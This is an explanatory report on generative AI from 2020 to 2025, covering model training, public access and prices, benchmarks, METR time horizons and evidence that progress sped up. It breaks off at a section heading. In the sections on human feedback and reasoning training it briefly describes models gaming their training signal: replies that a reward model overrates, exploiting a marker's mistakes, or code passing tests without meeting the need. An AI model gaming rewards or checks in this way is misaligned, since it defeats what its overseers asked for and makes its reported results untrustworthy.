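# How generative AI progressed from 2020 to 2025, and how far the gains reached coding, medical diagnosis, media and the wider economy

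## What did the public get between 2020 and 2025?

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces new text, images, sound, video or computer code in response to a request. In mid-2020 few people outside the field had used it. The best-known system was GPT-3, from the San Francisco company OpenAI. Developers had to apply to use it, and all it did was continue the text they typed. By the end of 2025 anyone with a phone could ask a far stronger system a question for free, and programmers were handing whole tasks to systems that wrote code, ran it and corrected it.

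### How a language model works

Each of these products is built around a model, a very large set of numbers (called parameters or weights) that a computer adjusts during training until the model's output resembles the training examples. A language model is a generative model for text. To train it, the computer takes a passage from a document, hides what follows, and has the model give a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability, and repeats the exercise an enormous number of times. This reduces a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a probability of 1 in 2 and 4.6 if it gave it 1 in 100. To write, the model predicts the next token in the same way, software picks one of the likely tokens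 and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

Training a model to predict text does not reward helpful answers, or even true ones. Describing its 2023 model GPT-4, OpenAI noted that the training text includes both right and wrong solutions to maths problems, and that after this stage of training the model needs careful prompting even to answer questions. GPT-3's first users had to do this prompting themselves. OpenAI (2020) described the service as "text in, text out". It returned a continuation that fitted the pattern of the prompt, so people "programmed" it by writing a few examples of what they wanted. A question typed without examples might get an answer or might get more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the web.

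A second stage of training deals with that. According to OpenAI (2022), human trainers for ChatGPT first wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the company trained the model to imitate them. The trainers then ranked several alternative replies to the same message. OpenAI used those rankings to build a "reward model", which predicts how highly a person would rate a reply, and adjusted the language model until its replies scored better. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In one of OpenAI's examples, two models were asked about Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. An older model, trained to follow single instructions, wrote that he was very excited about the visit. ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506, and then treated the question as a hypothetical.

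Training on human feedback changes how a model responds much more than what it can do. OpenAI found that it did not improve GPT-4's exam results, which seemed to come almost entirely from learning to predict text. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it admitted that nothing in this training could check whether an answer was true, and that the chatbot sometimes wrote plausible nonsense.

A chatbot is a language model tuned in this way, with a page where people type messages to it. The model receives the conversation so far before each reply, so it can answer follow-up questions. A reasoning model is a language model trained, by further reinforcement learning, to work through intermediate steps before it answers. The extra steps make it slower and more expensive to use. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, reports that OpenAI's reasoning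 model o1 was nearly six times as expensive as its ordinary model GPT-4o, and 30 times slower.

An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out, and the result is added to the model's input before it writes the next command. An agent can open a railway's website and book a train, rather than just explain how to do it as a chatbot would. In October 2024, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released a feature of this kind that let Claude move a cursor and type on the user's computer. Most AI-generated pictures and video come from diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step.

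### What people could use, and when

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to applicants on 11 June 2020 through an API (application programming interface), which lets one piece of software send requests to another. It kept the release small because it could not foresee every misuse and wanted to be able to cut people off. The service was free for its first two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). *The GPT-3 Family* records price plans from September that came to between $40 and $80 per million tokens (roughly 1,500 pages of text). On 18 November 2021, after 17 months, OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries. Tens of thousands of developers were on the platform by then. Most other people who came across GPT-3 in those months probably did so through somebody else's product.

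Programmers got a finished tool first. GitHub Copilot suggests the next line or a whole function as a programmer types. It was in beta from June 2021 (SiliconANGLE, *GitHub’s AI-powered developer assistant Copilot is now available to all programmers*, 2022). On 21 June 2022 GitHub, the site where much of the world's software is stored and shared, began selling it to individuals for $10 a month or $100 a year (GitHub, 2022). It was free for verified students and the maintainers of popular open-source projects.

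Two months later came an image generator called Stable Diffusion. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, explained that the crucial difference from OpenAI's DALL-E was that its makers had released the whole thing. From 22 August 2022, anyone could download the weights and run them at home, for commercial or personal use. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* put the requirement at 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good gaming computer had. Once a model's weights are public, its maker can't withdraw access from people who do harm with it, as it can with an API. OpenAI had given this as a reason for keeping GPT-3 on its own servers.

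OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free "research preview". Its underlying model belonged to a series that had finished training early that year, so the main gain in November was convenience. People could type into a box without writing code, applying for access or paying. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reported a million users within five days. On 1 February 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023) announced a $20-a-month subscription with faster replies and access at busy times. The free version remained available.

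Paying users first got a visibly better model in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Subscribers could use it with a cap on messages, while developers joined another waiting list. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of candidates on a simulated bar exam, while the previous generation, which free users still had, scored around the bottom 10%. Access to the first reasoning model, o1-preview, was even more limited. When OpenAI (2024) released it on 12 September 2024, paying customers could send it 30 messages a week, raised to 50 five days later. That December, the company added a more expensive plan, ChatGPT Pro, with unlimited use of its strongest models (Metz, 2024, *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT*).

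Access soon widened. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek (2025), a Chinese company, released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that it described as on a par with o1. People could try it on a chat website or download the weights under a licence that permits almost any use, including commercial use. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 (*GPT‑5 and the new era of work*, 2025), and Fortune (2025) reported that all ChatGPT users would get it free. Free access had limits; unlimited use came with the Pro plan, which cost $200 a month according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*. In the same month OpenAI launched a cheap plan, ChatGPT Go, in India. It later extended the plan to other countries, at $8 a month in the United States (*Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide*).

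The period ended with two releases in November 2025. On 18 November, Google made Gemini 3 Pro available to everyone in its Gemini app, which had more than 650 million monthly users according to *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025). Developers could also try it free, within limits (Kilpatrick, 2025, *Start building with Gemini 3*). Claude Opus 4.5 had no such free tier at launch. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* lists it under Anthropic's paid plans and gives its price per token for developers as a third of its predecessor's. In *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic presented the price cut as a way to bring its top tier of model to more users.

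Developers pay for each token they send to a model and each token it generates, and the price per token fell while the models improved. In an early cut in September 2022, OpenAI lowered the price of GPT-3 by two thirds and credited more efficient models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts prices for GPT-3 by two thirds*.

| Model | Price as of | Input, $ per million tokens | Output, $ per million tokens | Source |
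|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (largest version) | August 2022 | 60 | 60 | The Decoder |
| GPT-3 (largest version) | September 2022 | 20 | 20 | The Decoder |
| GPT-4 (standard version) | March 2023 | 30 | 60 | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 0.55 | 2.19 | DeepSeek |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.25 | 10 | *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* |
| Gemini 3 Pro (prompts up to 200,000 tokens) | November 2025 | 2 | 12 | Kilpatrick |
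| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 | 25 | Anthropic |

Output from GPT-5 cost a sixth as much per token as output from GPT-4 had two and a half years earlier. The saving per answer was smaller when GPT-5 reasoned at length, because customers also pay for the intermediate reasoning steps.

None of these models is current. In mid-2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 at the same developer price as Opus 4.5 and included it in a $20-a-month plan. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported that the model led testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index with 61 points. A weakness that researchers found in a 2025 model may well be gone from newer ones.

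### Capability, access, adoption and economic effect

People arguing about AI often confuse four things that can change independently: capability, access, adoption and economic effect. Capability is what a model can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. For example, a laboratory could give a model fifty sets of deal terms for supply contracts and have experienced lawyers mark the drafts without knowing who or what wrote them. Access is whether people can get hold of the model, at what price and within what limits. Adoption is the share of people or firms that use it. Economic effect is the resulting change in output, costs, wages or prices.

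Even if a model's legal drafts score highly, law firms don't benefit until the laboratory releases the model. Demonstrations of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, circulated from early 2024, but the company delayed its release until December to work on safety, according to the AI Index.

Suppose the laboratory now sells the contract model for $20 a month. A firm that can afford it has access, but may still not adopt it, perhaps because its clients forbid it to send their documents to an outside company, or because the partners tried a worse model two years ago and saw no reason to try again.

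In another firm, half the lawyers start using AI, and a first draft of a contract takes them twenty minutes instead of three hours. But the other side's lawyers still take two weeks to review it, so the deal closes on the same day as before, and if the firm charges a fixed fee, the client pays the same too. Negotiation is the weak link, a stage that AI has not sped up and that therefore limits total output. Any economic effect depends on how the lawyers use the hours they saved. They could raise output by drafting more contracts, or they could go home earlier, a benefit that few economic statistics would measure.

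Adoption can also shoot up without a matching leap in capability, as it did when ChatGPT gave far more people access to a model that was already months old. The 650 million monthly users of the Gemini app and the 5 million paid users that OpenAI claimed for its business products in August 2025 are measures of adoption. They don't show how much of their work people use these tools for, because someone who opens an app once a month can count as much in such totals as someone who has it open all day.

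### How researchers measure these things

Most claims about capability rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. MMLU, one of the best known, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Scores depend on how the tester runs the test. For example, OpenAI reported scores of 13% for GPT-4o and 83% for o1 on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the AI Index reported 9.3% and 74.4%.

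A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so high that it no longer separates them. The AI Index listed MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming exercises) as saturated. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks progress in the field, said it combined many benchmarks into a single index because of saturation.

Contamination means that a model's training data contains test questions or answers, which inflates its score. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included a minority of the problems on the exams it was given, but believed the results were representative.

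Randomized trials usually provide the best evidence of what happens once people start to use a tool, which benchmark scores cannot establish. These trials assign people or tasks to the tool by chance, so researchers can attribute differences in outcome to the tool. If a law firm merely compared lawyers who use the contract model with those who don't, the results might reflect which lawyers work faster, like new technology or have less work. Tossing a coin to decide whether to use the model on each new contract would even out those differences over enough contracts.

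## How fast did capability grow, and did it speed up?

In 2020, GPT-3 had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person about nine seconds. By the end of 2025, the best model tested could do the same for tasks that take almost six hours. Progress also seems to have sped up in 2024, at least in programming and mathematics, though it is uncertain by how much. These comparisons require putting models from very different years on one scale, which an ordinary benchmark can't do.

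### Why one benchmark is not enough

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, whose scores on three mathematics tests show how this happens. The smallest of Meta's LLaMA models got 11% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, in February 2023, and GPT-4 got 92% a month later. GPT-4 got only 1% on the OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice papers for a difficult American school competition, but GPT-5 got 91% in August 2025. On FrontierMath, a collection of much harder problems, GPT-4o scored 0% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 27%.

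The timing of progress looks different depending on the benchmark. Scores on GSM8K nearly stopped rising in 2023, while FrontierMath showed almost no progress until the end of 2024.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch's combined index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, both on the same scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula that connects them:

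expected score = σ(slope × (model capability − benchmark difficulty))

Here σ is the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Each benchmark has its own slope, which is low if the benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, so that scores climb gradually, and high if the questions are all about equally hard.

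Suppose the slope is 1. A model with capability 2 is two units above a test of difficulty 0, so it scores σ(2), or 88%. It is two units below a test of difficulty 4, where it scores σ(−2), or 12%. One more unit of capability raises the scores to 95% and 27%, a gain of 7 points on the easy test and 15 on the hard one. Another unit would add 23 points on the hard test but only 3 on the easy one, so the easy test's score would reflect little of the improvement.

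A computer estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together by searching for the values that best reproduce all the collected scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. For example, Epoch has a GSM8K score for the small LLaMA model but none for GPT-5. Gemini 1.5 Flash has scores on both GSM8K (82%) and the OTIS papers (4%), and GPT-5 was also tested on the OTIS papers. Many such overlaps link the old models to the new ones. To keep these links reliable, the researchers left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

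The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. The scores rise steadily over time, even though the fit doesn't use release dates and nothing else in the method forces that pattern.

A single number can't capture everything a model is good at. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but worse than predicted on a test that uses images. The index also depends on which tests exist. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without any change in the models. The collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning because benchmark makers favour those subjects.

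### METR's time horizon

A gain of 10 ECI points doesn't mean much to anyone who hasn't used both models. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which tests what AI agents can do on their own, chose a more familiar unit, the time a person needs for the same task.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics chip.

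The researchers then paid professionals, who had about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks while being timed. The professionals made over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean time of the successful attempts, an average that one very slow person can't distort much. For 21 tasks without a usable timing, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

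Next, each AI agent tried every task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a pass or a fail. The agents passed short tasks far more often than long ones. To summarise this, the researchers fitted the same S-shaped curve to each agent's results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

The task's length is t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. If β is 1 (with natural logarithms), the odds of success are h divided by t. An agent with a 60-minute horizon would then have odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour task.

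That example also shows how much a horizon depends on the chosen success rate. The same agent has a 50% horizon of an hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. In the real data, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same pace.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures how hard a task an agent can do, not how long it can keep working, as people often assume. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent may consistently succeed at some tasks near its horizon and consistently fail at others. GPT-5's horizon was originally estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

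The human times are those of a capable person new to the project. On a few real tasks from METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The AI agents performed as the contractors' times would predict. A task rated at two hours might therefore take the project's own programmer less than half an hour.

### How quickly the horizon doubled

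METR published new estimates in January 2026, using a larger set of 228 tasks. Since 2019, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every 196 days, which is 3.6-fold growth per year. Counting only from 2023, it doubled every 131 days (7-fold per year), and from 2024 every 89 days (17-fold per year). Progress counts as speeding up on this scale only if the doubling time gets shorter.

Comparing two models gives a rough check of the middle figure. GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes, about 91 times as long. That is six and a half doublings in 986 days, or about one every 150 days.

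A fitted line gives 131 days because it also uses the models in between. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, almost no advance in eight months. A straight line from the first model to the last would put it at about 10 minutes. Results like that pull the early end of the fitted line down and make it steeper.

In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in these estimates. Its software had penalized steep curves, which made every agent's curve slightly too shallow. This overstated the 50% horizons of the strongest models, which the correction cut by up to 20%, and tended to understate those of weak models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a corrected figure of about 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5, down from 5.3. Using that figure, the hand calculation gives a doubling every 154 days.

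The three doubling times were fitted before the correction, so they are probably a little too short. But a 20% cut in the horizon removes only a third of a doubling, and the horizon doubled more than six times between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

The table below shows both measures. The ECI scores come from data that Epoch AI published in September 2026, except GPT-3.5's, which Epoch AI estimated in an earlier analysis that went back to December 2021. GPT-3 has no ECI score because there were too few benchmark scores from 2020. For the horizons of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, METR tested later substitutes that OpenAI described as equivalent, because the original models were no longer available.

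| Model | Released | ECI | 50% time horizon | Version of the horizon estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | – | 9 seconds | Original tasks |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 119 | 36 seconds | Original tasks |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 3.5 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | 19 minutes | Original tasks |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 39 minutes | Original tasks |
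| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | 2 hours | January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3.6 hours | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | 4.9 hours | Corrected, March 2026 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153 | 5.9 hours | Corrected, March 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155 | 12 hours | Corrected, March 2026 |

The two measures agree well. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon. This agreement is some evidence that neither measure merely reflects the particular tests behind it.

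### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Kwa and colleagues already suspected a speed-up in early 2025. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon well above the long-run trend, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.006). But this was only one model, and people can nearly always find a recent stretch of a graph that looks steeper than the rest.

Epoch AI looked for a bend in the ECI more systematically, by fitting a line with one bend to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend, and the line fit best with the bend at 8 April 2024. The record score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

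A line that can bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch compared the two using AIC and BIC, which penalise a model for extra flexibility. The bent line scored better on both. When Epoch repeated the comparison on random resamples of the data, the bent line scored better about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC. The size of the change is much less certain, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times as fast as before, and the date could be anywhere between March 2023 and August 2024.

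This kind of search can find a speedup where there was none, so it isn't enough by itself. When Ho and colleagues ran theirs on simulated histories in which progress never sped up, it falsely detected a speedup in 38% of them on average. In the real data, they found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold.

The April date is also odd, because the first reasoning models came out five months later. The date may be early partly because Epoch required the two pieces of its line to meet. If capability really jumped in September 2024, a connected line would have to steepen before then to fit the jump.

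Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) provided a stronger test by comparing how well different kinds of curve would have predicted later results. The researchers fitted eight curves to the data up to a certain date, measured how far each one missed over the following six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. The curves ranged from the slowest, a straight line, to the fastest, a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a definite date. Between them were gentler accelerating curves, a line with a bend, and separate lines for reasoning models and all others.

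The analysis covered four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Progress on the first three sped up compared with a straight line from 2023 onwards. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fitted these measures best overall. Reasoning models started higher than the others and then improved two to three times as fast.

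Results on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its analysis could easily have missed a change in pace. The result is weak evidence against a general speed-up, though WeirdML is the only one of the four measures that wasn't close to what the companies were training for.

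The three positive results also overlap, so they shouldn't count as three separate confirmations. The ECI and the mathematics index both include the OTIS papers and FrontierMath, so a leap on those two benchmarks would raise both indices. METR's horizon is more independent, since it uses different tasks and a different method.

In September 2026, Epoch AI tested again whether progress had sped up, with nine more months of models than in its first analysis. The highest ECI score among reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Among other models, it had risen by 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. When the first reasoning models came out, their trend line was already almost 5 points above the line for other models, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

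*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured what models can do when they must answer at once, without writing out their steps (a "chain of thought", or CoT). Across 43 benchmarks, the time horizon under this condition had doubled only about once a year since 2019, and even GPT-5.5, from April 2026, reached only about three minutes. Much of the recent gain therefore seems to depend on models being able to work through a problem in writing, although METR's tasks are different and also involve tools. Several training methods changed within the same few months, and the trend lines can't separate their effects.

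It is less clear whether progress is still accelerating. A straight line has described the ECI record well since September 2024, which looks like a single shift to a faster pace. But Epoch AI found that several curves with continuing acceleration predicted nearly as well, and said it could not determine a precise growth rate.

### How much could the tasks mislead?

The most important limit on these findings is that the measures that show a speed-up mainly cover programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers in these subjects automatically, which makes them convenient for both testing and training. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose quality is harder to check. Even within software, Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those where the situation changes while the agent works, though agents improved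 at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks.

Early estimates are uncertain. GPT-3.5's ECI score of 119 has an interval from 104 to 122, and Epoch AI advises caution with all individual scores from before 2023. It says that leaving those models out does not change its conclusions much, and the September 2026 comparison started with GPT-4 anyway. METR's long-run trend depends more on old models. Writing for METR (2026) in January, one of the paper's main authors argued that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds, because the trend covers such an enormous range. That is true for the average pace since 2019, but errors in the early estimates matter more when judging whether the pace changed, because they alter the "before" half of the comparison.

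The choice of tasks affects the measured trend. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, going from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, though the models themselves had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, and considers the new set an improvement overall. The size of the speed-up differed between the two sets, but both showed faster growth in the later years.

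Some critics think there are too few tasks to support the conclusions people draw from them. *How to game the METR plot* objects to sweeping inferences from "just 14 samples". It points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet received a horizon of 59 minutes because its failures on all the two-to-four-hour tasks pulled the whole curve down. This is a fair criticism of any single model's number, but it is a weaker objection to the trend. One reader replied in the discussion of that piece that many other curves fit the data reasonably and produce the same exponential growth. An unusually easy or hard batch of tasks also tends to shift every model's horizon in the same direction, which is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any single model's horizon.

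The human times for long tasks are the weakest part of the evidence. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. Random errors in those estimates would not create much of a false speed-up. When METR tried to remove their effect statistically, it found that they had made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. But if the estimators consistently overestimated how long the long tasks take, models would seem to improve suddenly just as they became able to do them. METR acknowledged in January 2026 that it could be misjudging the acceleration of 2025 for this reason.

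Errors in the estimated human times for long tasks would have to be large to explain the whole speed-up. If the horizon had doubled every 196 days from 3.6 minutes in November 2023, it would have reached about 50 minutes by November 2025. The corrected estimate for Opus 4.5 is nearly six times that. Such errors could account for part of the gap, but they would not explain why the ECI, which doesn't use human times, also began rising faster in the same period.

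The combined evidence for a speed-up in programming and mathematics is good. On the ECI, a reasonable central estimate is that the pace doubled, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight increase to a tripling. These measures don't show whether progress also sped up in other kinds of work.

### Where the measures stood in 2026

In data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026, the highest ECI score was 162.5, achieved by Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June. The record rose by only 4 points in the 15 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by more than 32 in the next two years.

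No model released between then and mid-August, when the data end, scored higher than Fable 5. The trend line had reached 164.5 by mid-August, with a 90% prediction interval of 161.2 to 169.9, so the pause was within the normal scatter. Extending the line to early December 2026 gives about 169, with an interval of 165 to 175.

METR's scale had problems sooner. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a corrected horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, but that number is very sensitive to how it is calculated. The task set contained no task longer than 30 hours and few long tasks that the model reliably failed. With so little data on long tasks, the shape of the curve at that end depended partly on results for short tasks.

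METR demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's record to show that it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, including the few it had actually failed. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. With those failures removed, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

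Other reasonable analysis choices also changed the estimate. The horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when only the tasks METR has kept private were counted, mostly because Opus 4.6 had done extremely well on a few public ones. METR found no sign that the model had memorised those public tasks, and Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them. Allowing for errors in the human times lowered the estimate by 25 to 40%, though METR considers that adjustment very uncertain. Most of these alternative estimates fell within the original confidence interval, which was very wide.

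An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, according to Metavert. METR added the model to the graph on 8 May 2026, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Too few of those tasks are hard enough to show where such a model starts to fail, so the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. METR is working on longer tasks.

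## What produced the gains, and why did they become cheap?

Most of the early gains came from bigger training runs. From late 2024, new kinds of training and more computation per answer became more important, and by late 2026 AI was probably speeding up AI research itself. The price of a given level of performance fell throughout, probably largely because newer models needed much less computation to reach it.

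### Larger training runs

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For leading language models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Companies ran more chips at once, ran them for longer and bought better ones. The cost of a training run grew more slowly, 3.5-fold a year, because each dollar bought more computing.

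Companies spent this money partly because they could predict some of the return. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish published "scaling laws" for language models. They trained models of many sizes and found that loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, fell smoothly by about 11% with each tenfold increase in compute. They advised putting most of the extra compute into larger models rather than more text. GPT-3 therefore had 175 billion parameters but was trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

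In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann found that this advice was wrong. The team trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to the results:

penalty = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Even a perfect model would have a loss of 1.69, because text can't be fully predicted. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to train on less text. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. By the formula, its limited training text added 0.25 to its loss, while its limited size added only 0.05.

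The team trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, using 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Its two terms are 0.08 and 0.16, which add up to less than Gopher's, and it beat Gopher by more than 7 points on MMLU. Chinchilla was also cheaper to use because, at a quarter of Gopher's size, it needed about a quarter of the computation for each token it generated.

### Human feedback

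Larger models were still awkward to use until companies trained them on people's rankings of their replies. The reward model at the centre of this method uses the same S-shaped function σ as the capability index:

chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B = σ(score of A − score of B)

People should prefer a reply that scores two points higher than another 88% of the time. OpenAI trained the language model to get higher scores but penalised it for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Without that penalty, a model can learn to give odd replies that the reward model overrates and people dislike.

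This training made models much more useful for relatively little compute. In OpenAI's 2022 tests, people preferred the replies of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. For the largest version, this reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. But people's preferences are an unreliable guide to whether a difficult answer is correct.

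### Training models to reason

Reasoning training replaces the human judge with an automatic check. A simple version works like this:

1. The model makes, say, 16 attempts at a maths problem with a known answer, writing out its steps each time. The attempts differ because software picks each token partly at random.
2. A program gives each attempt 1 point if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
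3. The program subtracts the average. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt ends up with +0.75 and each wrong one with −0.25.
4. The computer adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. It then moves on to the next problem, and repeats the whole process many times.

The model can learn to reason without being shown how. If attempts that include double-checking succeed more often, the model learns to double-check more. DeepSeek tested this with R1-Zero, which it trained without human-written examples of reasoning. R1-Zero's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

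If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs problems that the model sometimes solves, which is probably one reason it became widely used only after years of larger training runs had produced models good enough to start from.

This training also needs a fast way to mark answers. One pass through 10,000 problems, with 16 attempts each, produces 160,000 answers. Software can mark that many by checking numerical answers or running tests on code. A lawyer who took 20 minutes to mark each of 160,000 draft contracts would need about 27 years of full-time work. Another model could do the marking, but the model in training may learn to exploit the marker's mistakes. Code has a milder form of this problem, since a program can pass every test and still not do what the customer wanted.

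This training coincided with the faster progress that began in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that a straight-line forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's models. Every model that set a new record on their scale after that was a reasoning model.

### More computation per answer, and tools

Reasoning models improve partly by writing more before they answer. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all later use, but it pays for the extra writing each time the model answers. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* treats it as an open question how much recent progress came from this extra writing.

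Models also take on bigger jobs, which can raise the bill on its own. Suppose an agent used to spend $1 on a task that would cost $50 to have a person do, and now spends $20 on a task that would cost $1,000. The bill has risen twentyfold but is still 2% of the human cost. Only a rise in that percentage would mean that the agent was relying on extra computation to succeed.

Spending more per attempt can save money. If wrong answers are easy to spot and discard, the average cost of a correct answer is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. A 1-cent attempt that works 10% of the time costs 10 cents per correct answer, while a 6-cent attempt that works 90% of the time costs under 7. The 2025 paper *Cost-of-Pass* found that reasoning models had done the most to lower this cost for complex quantitative tasks, and small models had done the most for basic ones. It also found that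 asking an existing model the same question several times and taking the most common answer was rarely worth the extra cost.

Tools also helped by letting a model find its mistakes before they spread. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of getting through 20 steps without an error. If running its code exposes four out of five errors and the agent fixes those, its reliability per step rises to 99% and its chance of getting through all 20 steps rises to 82%. Software built around a model can also break a large project into tasks the model can handle, as Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes for Codex and Claude Code.

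### Getting more from the same compute

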